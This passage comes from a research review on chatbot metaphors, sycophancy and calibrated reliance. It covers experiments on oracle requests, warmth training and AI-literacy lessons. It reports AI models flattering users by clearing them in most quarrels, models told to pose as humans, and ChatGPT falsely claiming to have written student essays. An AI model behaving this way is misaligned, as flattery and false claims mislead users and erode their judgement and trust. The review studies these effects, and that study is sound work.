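This looks like self-deception, though part of the gap may come from the measure. The survey defined the deliberator role by its purpose, getting "more information to make a judgment". The logs record only wording, and someone can ask "Was she unfair?" to inform her own judgement. Still, when the donors saw charts of their logged use, most (51) accepted them as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 19 planned to ask for fewer judgements. The researchers didn't check whether they did.

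### What leads people to ask

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment to find out why people make oracle requests. Each of 520 Americans discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. Everyone was actually talking to one of three recent models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers instructed the models to pose as human with the second group.

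They also analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 people in an earlier experiment on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In that experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) assigned people to talk for three weeks to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral.

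| Comparison | Oracle requests | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner described as AI or as human, all messages | 20.0% and 11.1% | Yes, but the partner's style differed too |
| The same, first message only | 29.7% and 26.4% (not significant) | Yes |
| Affirming, challenging or neutral AI | 5.4%, 5.5% and 4.4% | Yes |
| Metaphor for AI warmer by one standard deviation | 55% higher odds of making at least one | No |

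The first message is the best evidence of people's expectations, because they wrote it before seeing any reply. In that message, believing that the partner was an AI made little detectable difference. If each person sent seven messages, the shares in later messages were about 18% and 9%, so nearly all of the gap appeared during the conversation. A model acting as an assistant may invite requests that a model acting as a fellow participant doesn't, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the belief.

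More oracle requests also didn't mean more influence. People's leanings shifted about as much after talking to the AI (1.03 points) as after talking to the supposed human (1.06), and they rated the two about equally trustworthy. Across the whole sample, people who made at least one oracle request shifted more than those who made none (1.16 compared with 0.89), but the people who made requests may have been more undecided to begin with.

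The finding in the bottom row of the table is unusual because it links people's own metaphors to what they then did. The researchers asked for the metaphor before the conversation and had a language model rate its warmth. About 65% of the people who knew they were talking to an AI made at least one oracle request, and odds 55% higher than that would mean about 75%. But people who like AI may both describe it warmly and be more willing to ask it for decisions, without the warm description causing the requests.

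The three-week experiment gives stronger evidence of causation, but the effect was small. People made about one more oracle request per 100 messages with either the affirming or the challenging AI than with the neutral one. Acting like a supportive friend can't fully explain the increase, since the challenging AI had the same effect, but both AIs took sides. People also seem to have adapted to what each version offered, increasingly asking the affirming AI to interpret situations and the challenging AI to evaluate them.

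### Agreement and trust

Researchers seldom tell people that a chatbot is their friend, but it can act like one by agreeing with the user, writing warmly and remembering earlier conversations. Experiments have mostly varied agreement and warmth.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often models agree with users. One test used crowd verdicts in place of right answers, drawing on 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but 11 models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

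In their main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, people who talked to the agreeing version thought themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. They also rated the agreeing version as more capable and reliable (by 8%) and said they were more likely to use it again (by 13%). The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reaches the same conclusion.

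The first experiment compared an AI that approved with one that condemned, so some of the difference may have come from the critical AI changing people's minds. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI for comparison instead. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, they found that a single conversation with an agreeing AI didn't make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. Blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, but the results suggest that agreement by itself distorts judgement less than the first experiment implies.

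Agreement can also reduce trust when users can see that it is mistaken. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those whose model agreed with false factual beliefs chose to trust it only 58% of the time. Their trust also fell by the end, while trust rose in the comparison group. The experiments on labels also suggested that people correct an impression when they can see evidence against it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they behaved well in a quarrel rarely gets such evidence.

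A friendly tone doesn't necessarily make agreement more convincing. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) varied tone and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. A chatbot that paid compliments and adapted its opinion to the user's seemed less authentic and lost trust, while a neutral-sounding one that adapted its opinion gained trust.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* offers similar evidence. In an experiment with 804 people who read about imaginary quarrels, Cheng and colleagues rewrote half of the AI's replies in the tone of a close friend. The tone didn't affect how right readers thought they were. Judging by the published coefficients, agreement raised their trust in the AI's morals by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the wording was machine-like, but hardly at all when it was friendly. The estimate of that difference is imprecise. But in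 both of the paper's experiments, participants praised the agreeing AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Flattery may work best when it seems to come from an impartial source, which would make the oracle a riskier model for a personal adviser than the friend.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

All of these effects come from single conversations, but friendships develop over time. In the three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal topics with an AI in 12 sessions or to use no AI. The researchers chose topics on which approval could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody.

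People who used the affirming AI felt more understood, found it more helpful and had stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one. They still preferred to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. These are all self-reports, and they don't show how often people followed the advice or whether it was good.

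The researchers erased the chatbot's history after each conversation, so its memory can't explain the results. People still felt slightly more understood by both the neutral and the affirming AI as the weeks went on. Ibrahim and colleagues expect persistent memory to strengthen such effects, but their experiment didn't test this.

Many people also choose an AI that agrees with them when they can compare it with others. In another of their experiments, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

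*LLMs as Oracles* reports a similar split in preferences. Cheng and colleagues trained four small models to give fewer verdicts and more help with thinking. People who chose the response they preferred picked the retrained models' answers 46% of the time, while people asked to imagine reasoning the matter out themselves picked them 53% of the time. A company that trains its chatbot on immediate preferences would therefore tend to get one that gives verdicts.

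### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

If Daniel's chatbot sounds like a friend, its tone might affect its answers as well as his reaction to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They told it to write "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend", according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained the models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers.

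Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the averages in the results. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. This is unfortunate for people who treat a chatbot as a friend, because people often turn to friends when they are sad.

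Training a model on almost anything can damage it, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. This suggests that warmth caused the errors, although a concise style might itself improve accuracy and exaggerate the contrast.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused most of the drop in accuracy. They rebuilt the training set with more conversations (15,870) and also trained models on the original replies, with no change of tone, a comparison the earlier study lacked. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged across three tests that the earlier study also used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA).

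| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Both kinds of training lowered accuracy by about six points on average, so the tone made no consistent difference. When Shi and colleagues used training examples that resembled the tests, warm training reduced accuracy much less. But it still lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Models trained to vary their tone with the subject did better on that test than the uniformly warm ones.

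The two studies conflict less than the title of the second suggests. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. In the earlier study, only the smallest warm model got noticeably worse at a test of general knowledge. The cold comparison used much larger models, and training harmed them only when it made them warmer. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes a modest loss of accuracy in warmer models. Warm training probably does carry its own risk, but the size of that risk depends on the model and the training data, and a developer can reduce it. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show whether today's friendlier chatbots are less accurate.

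In the experiment on factual search, a warm style made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers. If the same style also makes a model more likely to be wrong, users could trust it more even though they have reason to trust it less.

### When it is reasonable to take the advice

Asking a chatbot for a judgement about one's life can still be sensible if the answer covers things the user has missed. People have always asked friends, doctors and priests what to do, but someone who needs to send an awkward message at midnight may have no better option than a chatbot. Donors in the *LLMs as Oracles* study said they turned to AI because it was available when they needed it (81%), quicker or easier than asking a person (65%) and less judgemental (58%).

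How much weight a verdict deserves depends on how often the adviser would have given it anyway. Suppose Daniel asks whether he was in the wrong in a quarrel with his flatmate, and the chatbot says he wasn't. By Bayes' rule,

odds that he was in the right, after the verdict = odds before × P(cleared | in the right) ÷ P(cleared | in the wrong)

If readers' votes count as the truth, the Reddit test puts the bottom of the fraction, the rate at which people in the wrong are cleared, at 0.51. The top can't exceed 1, so the verdict can at most roughly double the odds that Daniel was in the right. If he thought the chances were even, he should now put the probability at no more than 66%. A verdict from an adviser that clears everybody would leave it at 50%.

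Criticism from the same chatbot would be more informative, because a model that tends to agree with users rarely blames one who has done nothing wrong. If it blames him, he has good reason to reconsider. He can't apply this rule to every product, because models differ and the test dates from 2025. But it makes calibration meaningful even for some personal questions, if people accept a standard such as the judgement of impartial readers.

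Comfort differs from advice because users can judge for themselves whether they feel heard. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which companion chatbots improved people's mood and reduced loneliness, along with others in which users became emotionally dependent. In the three-week experiment, people felt better after talking to the affirming AI than to the other versions, but which version they used made no difference to their emotional well-being over the whole period. So a chatbot can be good company in the moment without being a good adviser. People expect both from a friend, so the friend metaphor makes this difference easy to overlook.

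### Differences between people and countries

The experiments on sycophancy offer little evidence that loneliness or naivety explains who is susceptible. The effects in the three-week study weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI. Age and gender did predict how people worded their requests. In ThoughtTrace, men made more oracle requests than women, and people under 34 made more than older people, though these are only associations.

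Culture may matter more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that users sent more messages to a human-like chatbot, but that any overall effect on trust was small at most. In Brazil, however, users of the human-like design reported more trust and were more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human-like name and tone but no added warmth lowered both measures. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. The results are a reason to doubt that the American experiments on sycophancy would turn out the same everywhere.

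### Which comes first, the friend or the reliance?

The evidence supports an influence in both directions, but researchers have only tested features of the product as causes. When a chatbot agrees with people, they feel more understood, trust it more and become more inclined to ask its advice. In the other direction, people came to feel more understood over 12 conversations even when the chatbot stayed neutral and remembered nothing. There was no comparison group that used the AI less, but the trend suggests that a chatbot can come to seem more like a friend simply through use.

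There is much less evidence that thinking of a chatbot as a friend causes reliance by itself. People with warmer metaphors asked for more judgements, but nobody assigned them those metaphors. The video that presented LLMs as companions changed people's beliefs without detectably changing how often they accepted factual answers. People who thought they were talking to a human asked for fewer judgements than those who knew they were talking to an AI. People may talk decisions over with a chatbot they see as a friend, but let it decide only when they also think it knows better than they do.

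## Teaching with metaphors: does AI literacy improve calibration?

In May 2023 several students at Texas A&M University could not graduate because a teacher had failed them for using ChatGPT. He had pasted their assignments into the chatbot and asked whether it had written them, and it said it had. But ChatGPT had no access to its past output and no way to recognise machine-written text. It has also said it wrote passages from *Crime and Punishment*. Gupta, Atef and colleagues (2024), in *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?*, think the teacher imagined a being that remembers what it has done, and they use the case to argue that people should learn to examine their metaphors.

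A lesson could have offered him a better metaphor. If he had thought of ChatGPT as an improvising actor who goes along with whatever a partner suggests, he would have expected it to say "yes" about almost any essay. A new metaphor improves calibration if it helps people correctly predict when answers will be wrong. This one is easy to apply, but it will mislead him in other ways. He might assume, for example, that ChatGPT knows when it is making things up, as an actor does.

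A different lesson would have students compare several metaphors and criticise each one. For example, ChatGPT doesn't remember what happened, as a witness does, or give the same result every time, as a calculator does. With practice, students might get used to asking where a comparison fails, and ask again when they are about to rely on an answer. However, they may not think to ask at that point, because the answer is already on the screen and looks finished.

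The lesson could also explain, without a metaphor, that the model composes its reply from the conversation and whatever else the product supplies. The learner would then have to work out that an essay pasted into the box contains no record of who wrote it, so the reply can't be based on one. This is the most accurate of the approaches, but it depends on that inference and doesn't by itself show which answers are wrong.

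All of these lessons could also leave him suspicious of everything, which would be blanket caution and not better calibration.

### Lessons built on metaphors

To educators, "AI literacy" means the knowledge and skills people need to use AI well. Gupta and colleagues want to teach critical AI literacy, which adds questions about bias, power and harm. The four researchers collected metaphors such as "fast food", "clueless intern" and "colonizing loudspeaker" from papers, social media, workshops and conversations. Each researcher then answered seven questions about every metaphor, such as what feelings it evokes, where it helps or harms, and how it portrays the relationship between people and AI.

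In this method, called collaborative autoethnography, researchers treat their own experience as data. Gupta and colleagues didn't teach a class or measure anyone's reliance for the study, and they don't claim that their conclusions hold for other people.

Their case for using several metaphors draws on science teaching. Comparing electric current to flowing water helps beginners picture it but may leave them wondering how water gets into the wires. Teachers can point out where the comparison fails and add a second metaphor for what the first leaves out. The researchers disagreed about which metaphors suit chatbots. Some preferred comparisons with things that have no mind, such as a calculator, but others objected that a calculator is much simpler and more predictable than an LLM. That objection matters for calibration because a user who expects a calculator's consistency has no reason to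 ask a question twice.

The idea has spread into teaching without evidence of how it affects reliance. eCampusOntario's *Monitoring, Evaluation, and Reflection on AI Use*, a guide for learners, turns it into a reflective exercise. *Whose metaphor is it anyway?* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 paper, again uses the researchers' own reflections to analyse metaphors they had come across in workshops and classrooms.

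Roe, Furze and Perkins (2024) give more detailed lesson plans in *Funhouse Mirror or Echo Chamber?*. They listed common metaphors for AI and judged whether each was familiar, explained something about AI, encouraged criticism and suited classroom activities. They chose four and wrote an activity for each, intended for university students of any subject. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how each activity could help calibration, which was not their main aim.

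| Metaphor | What students do | Possible use in judging answers |
|---|---|---|
| Funhouse mirror | Give several AI systems the same prompt and compare the results | When factual answers conflict, at least one is wrong |
| Map | Chart what AI tools cover on a topic and whose views are missing | Answers on thinly covered topics need more checking |
| Echo chamber | Keep asking for healthy breakfasts and watch the suggestions narrow | Little, because a narrow answer can still be right |
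| Black box | Have several tools complete "the cat sat on the…" | Asking twice can expose a guess |

After each activity, students discuss whether the metaphor is a good one. This discussion is needed because some of the comparisons are loose. For example, the black box lesson presents varied endings to a sentence as evidence that AI output can't be explained. But the variation comes largely from the element of chance in picking each word, which programmers understand well. People can't easily explain why the model gave each word the probability it did. A student who confuses the two might conclude that all of a chatbot's answers are equally arbitrary.

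Roe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet validated the exercises in practice. The published version, *Reflecting Reality, Amplifying Bias?* (2025), recommends the same four metaphors.

Two studies of students at work suggest what such lessons might encourage. *To Use or to Refuse?* (2025) describes an engineering design course in which students who treated AI as a teammate compared models and investigated when the models disagreed. Some held "hallucination fire-drills". These students show that a friendly metaphor doesn't have to make people careless. But nobody assigned the students their metaphors, so the ones who saw AI as a teammate may have been more engaged to begin with.

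Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, analysed students' conversations with chatbots and their written reflections. The students judged answers by eight standards: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the task, personalisation, practicality, creativity, ethics and bias. This makes reliance harder to measure. If a tenant rejects an accurate summary of tenancy law because it ignores her lease, researchers running an experiment would count that as underreliance, even though she judged the answer well.

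None of this work measured how often learners accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. No published trial appears to have compared how a metaphor-based lesson and a plain explanation affect calibration. The video that presented LLMs as machines explained how they produce text, but it didn't change overall reliance. Most of the other evidence about teaching comes from explanations and warnings that don't depend on a metaphor.

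### Five minutes of reading

Short lessons had some success before chatbots became common. Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a written warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data, and overreliance fell. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru (2025) summarise both studies in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, then report a less encouraging study of their own.

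Their participants were 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school. About half, chosen at random, read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The rest read the same introduction followed by an explanation of next-word prediction, examples of ChatGPT's mistakes and advice on using it. Reading took about four minutes. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a worked solution from GPT-4o. Four of the solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, the students either used GPT-4o's solution or picked an answer themselves. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages.

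| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted (overreliance) | 56% | 49% |
| Right solutions rejected (underreliance) | 19% | 37% |
| Solutions misjudged, out of 8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| *d'* | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Over the eight puzzles, the students who had the full lesson rejected an average of 0.3 more incorrect solutions and 0.7 more correct ones. This is worse than a general increase in caution, which would leave *d'* unchanged.

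The rise in underreliance was statistically significant (p = .025), but the fall in overreliance was not. The study had too few students to estimate the size of either effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru suggest that any effect a larger study found would probably be small, but their data don't rule out a large one.

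The measure of underreliance is also open to question. A student who declined a solution might have thought it was wrong, or might simply have wanted to solve the puzzle. Wanting to solve it is hardly a failure of judgement, and a lesson on using ChatGPT wisely could encourage it. The researchers also removed ChatGPT's answer from the options given to students who declined it, so a student who then worked out the same answer couldn't choose it.

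The lesson didn't make students slower to decide. Slower students accepted fewer wrong solutions, but those who took longer over the right solutions also rejected more of them. Puppart and Aru take the first pattern as a sign that careful thought protects people, but both patterns would also appear if students who spent more time were more inclined to do the puzzles themselves.

The lesson did make students feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not much better informed about its limitations, even though a good part of the text covered them. Perhaps students already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes and needed help spotting them in algebra.

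How cautious people should be about asking a chatbot for health advice depends on the question as well as the answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested two lessons, a short animation and a set of images, on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*). The analysis covered 592 people. In scenarios where bad advice could do serious harm, willingness to ask ChatGPT averaged about 3.1 out of 5 with neither lesson, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after the animation. In lower-risk scenarios, the lessons made no detectable difference.

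This looks like selective caution, and a trust questionnaire would not have shown it, since trust in ChatGPT simply fell. But Ayre and colleagues asked what people intended to do in hypothetical situations, and intending not to ask ChatGPT is different from recognising a wrong answer. Someone who stops asking might also get worse advice elsewhere, or none.

### Two hours of practice

A longer lesson leaves time to practise. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. It covered how LLMs generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong or incomplete. Then, in small groups, the pupils received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

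Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually one based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace with their own. Nobody told them that half of the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed. After reading the chatbot's reply, they judged whether it was correct and could ask a follow-up question.

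| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts accepted | 79% | 74% |
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 67% | 52% |
| Follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The evidence that the workshop made pupils more selective is weak. The workshop group accepted 15 percentage points fewer incomplete prompts but only 5 points fewer complete ones, so it was more cautious mainly where caution was useful. However, the workshop's effect didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of prompt (p = .23). Clerc and colleagues also calculated *d'* for each pupil, treating complete prompts as the ones to accept. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = .15).

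The follow-up questions are stronger evidence that the workshop changed behaviour. Pupils who had attended were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt. In that group, those who asked more also wrote better final answers. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils more with acting on problems they had noticed than with noticing them.

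This could also explain an odd result with the complete prompts. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points lower on problems where they replaced a complete prompt than on problems where they kept it. Pupils in the workshop group scored slightly higher when they replaced it. Rejecting a good prompt does less harm if the learner knows what to do next. A lesson that makes learners suspicious without teaching them how to resolve their doubts is therefore likely to do more harm than one that does both.

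When judging the chatbot's replies, the workshop group distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete prompts, which is close to a measure of calibration. However, the analysis included only problems on which pupils had accepted the suggested prompt, and the workshop had changed which prompts they accepted. The comparison may therefore involve somewhat different pupils and problems.

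School timetables, rather than random assignment, decided which classes attended the workshop, and another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as ability in science. Neither the lesson nor the test included checking answers against outside sources, which Clerc and colleagues left out deliberately.

Pupils' questionnaire answers about their attitudes to AI and how they monitor their own thinking predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores. Individual attitudes hardly changed after the workshop. Schools that evaluate an AI course by asking pupils what they learned could therefore miss a useful effect or report one that doesn't exist.

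### Reminders at the moment of use

Learners have to remember a lesson until they meet a doubtful answer, whereas a warning can appear beside the answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three aids with plain advice from GPT-4o in an experiment with 400 Americans. One group saw the same disclaimer under every piece of advice, reminding them to verify it. A second group saw the advice with highlights on words the model had given a low probability. A third group saw advice that the researchers had rewritten to argue for an answer without stating it.

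Participants answered difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They answered each question, saw the advice and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was good about as often as it was bad. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer, and its *d'* values were calculated from the published rates.

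| Logic questions | Overreliance | Underreliance | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Answer left implicit | 37% | 42% | 0.5 |

Highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 points but raised underreliance by 14, so it mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other, although the rise in underreliance was not significant by itself. Only the disclaimer lowered both rates. To test this, Bo and colleagues divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. The ratio was 1.2 with plain advice and 1.6 with the disclaimer (p = .04).

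It is surprising that a fixed sentence would help people tell good advice from bad, because the sentence is the same for both and could help only by making people read more carefully. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt habitual agreement. But they tested this ratio twelve times, since they tested each of three aids once on the logic questions and under three definitions of reliance on the jars. One result with a p-value of .04 in twelve tests is about what chance would produce.

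On the jars, no aid significantly improved the ratio. Leaving the answer implicit had the clearest downside. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57%, but underreliance rose from 9% to 33%. Since *d'* was about 0.3 in both cases, almost all of this change came from people being more cautious about all advice, good or bad. They had to finish a calculation to find out what the advice was, and many seem to have decided that it wasn't worth the effort.

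Other tests of general warnings have also been discouraging. In two image-classification experiments, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice that got worse as the task went on. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from their German research centre, TRR 318, urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Blanchard and colleagues describe a misinformation study in which interventions about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the specific falsehoods it produced.

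Telling people where an AI system tends to fail can work better than telling them only that it makes mistakes. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, this information improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. Chiang and Yin's warning similarly named a condition under which the AI did worse. People who know which kinds of question the AI tends to get wrong have a reason to treat some answers differently from others, while a general warning applies to every answer and so favours rejecting more of them.

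Knowing which answers to check can make a large difference, even when people do the same amount of checking. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot 100 questions. Half are about well-documented matters, where it is right 96% of the time, and half are about local or obscure ones, where it is right 60% of the time. It gives 22 wrong answers in total. If she has time to check 50 answers and chooses them at random, she will check about 11 of the wrong ones. If she knows to check the local and obscure half, she will check 20.

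### Can knowing more make people worse?

AI literacy lessons are based on the assumption that people who understand AI use it better. Several surveys and experiments have compared people who already know more about AI with people who know less, and the results appear to conflict.

Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, partly because it seems more magical to them. If so, teaching might reduce enthusiasm by making AI seem ordinary. Puppart and Aru cite a study of clinicians with a similar pattern, in which those not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those extremely familiar with it.

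Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who used ChatGPT on a task overestimated how well they had done, and that the more AI-literate among them overestimated the most, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. The Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the least able people to overestimate themselves the most, disappeared when people used AI.

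These findings can both be true because they concern different judgements. Tully and colleagues studied whether people want to use AI, and Fernandes and colleagues studied how well people think they have done with it. Someone who knows a lot about chatbots may give them fewer tasks, choose those tasks carefully, and then be too confident that she caught every mistake. A newcomer may use a chatbot for everything and be less sure of the results. Neither is well calibrated, and a lesson that taught the newcomer to be more selective could also make her overconfident.

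There is conflict over whether teaching people about AI should make them trust it less. If low literacy leads to excessive enthusiasm, more knowledge should bring reliance down to a sensible level. But if knowledge also makes people more confident that they can supervise the machine, it could lead them to check its work less. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. Knowing how a model works may be enough to stop someone asking it who wrote an essay, but it doesn't help much with finding a mistake in a long argument.

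Both findings are associations, though, so they don't show how a lesson would affect calibration. Confident people may learn more about AI because they enjoy technology, and may also overrate their performance for reasons unrelated to what they know. If researchers measure literacy by asking people to rate their own knowledge, the scale will partly measure confidence, so a high score would predict overconfidence almost by definition. The French pupils' self-reports were unrelated to how they used the chatbot, which is a reason to be wary of such scales.

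The randomised evidence gives little sign that lessons cause overconfidence. The Estonian students who read the full text were about as confident in their puzzle answers (3.6 out of 5) as those who read only the introduction (3.7). However, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and four minutes of reading may be too little to make students feel like experts. The lesson did not reduce confidence either, although lower confidence would have been appropriate for students who misjudged more than a third of the solutions.

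Overconfidence may have more to do with using AI than with knowing about it. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people gained more confidence on the logic questions when they made the wrong decision about whether to take the advice than when they made the right one. Among those who took the advice, only the group with the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good. This suggests that people need feedback on how well they judge a chatbot's answers. A lesson could have learners mark a set of answers as right or wrong and then show them their overreliance and underreliance.

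### Questions instead of a slogan

Several recent proposals try to improve on one-line metaphors. Lin offers a small model of how LLM products work and uses it to correct six common misconceptions. It consists of four distinctions: between a model's training and the finished product, between the answers it could give and the one a user sees, between the places where a product can store information, and between doing a task competently and being an agent with beliefs and intentions.

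The storage distinction would have helped the Texan teacher. ChatGPT had no list of essays it had written for students in its trained values, the conversation or any separate records, so its claim to have written the essays was not evidence that it had. Lin's question about memory is where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it. The answer would be different for a product that searches a user's earlier conversations, so the question will stay useful longer than a fixed rule.

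Ruth can use the distinction between training and product to ask whether the chatbot looked up the deadline or answered from what it learned in training. If it looked the deadline up, she can open the page. Lin's questions lead users to evidence about the particular answer, which a metaphor usually doesn't do. However, his paper is conceptual and contains no data on whether people who learn the model judge answers better. He wrote it for debates about science and policy, and someone trying to settle a quarrel may not stop to go through four distinctions.

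Lin's own evidence suggests that how people work with AI can matter more than what they know about it. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with just their usual resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy reached 82% to 85%, compared with 75% with usual resources.

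The doctors in the first trial had presumably rejected or never drawn out much of what the model could offer, so the problem was at least partly underreliance. The new procedure had the doctors commit to their own view first and made the AI's view harder to ignore. Teaching people a routine such as "answer first, then compare" may be easier than teaching them when a model is reliable. But the trial can't show which part of the procedure helped, and participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues misjudged a lot of advice even though they also answered first.

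### New metaphors on the screen

So and colleagues propose replacing the friendly chat window with designs that build different metaphors into the product itself. These range from "anti-anthropomorphic" designs, which expose the system's workings, to "hyper-anthropomorphic" ones, which make the system so uncannily human that users feel uncomfortable and keep their distance. One existing example is a boombox that generates music to suit someone's dancing, which people treat as an object rather than a partner. Another is a feathered parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, a physical version of the stochastic parrot. The researchers also sketch animations that would show what the model is doing while a chatbot prepares its reply.

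They argue that a good metaphor should signal uncertainty and likely failures, make the system's differences from humans as obvious as its similarities, and help users decide when to use it at all. It should also distinguish between generating text, revising it and reasoning, which could help with calibration. When a chatbot shortens Daniel's letter, he can compare the result with the original, but he needs an outside source to check a legal deadline it generates. An interface that marked the difference would show him when he needs one.

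Much of So and colleagues' proposal is meant instead to show users the labour, data, energy and water behind a chatbot. People may have good reasons to care about these, but knowing that annotators labelled the training data doesn't help anyone decide whether fourteen days is correct. An uncomfortable interface might also lead to blanket caution, as the implicit answers did with the jars. The researchers reply that friction can be useful, citing earlier work in which showing people several responses reduced overreliance. That example is promising because the responses can disagree, which gives users evidence about the answer as well as a reason to slow down. Their paper doesn't test the new metaphors on users.

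*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends giving people simple summaries of how a model can be expected to behave. Developers publish scores on technical tests, but few people know what 85% on such a test means for their own questions. Simple summaries would correct the guesses people make from a few good or bad answers. Ruth, in the example above, would need a summary that listed error rates for different kinds of question, because she couldn't use a single average to work out which half of her answers to check.

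### A metaphor for each task

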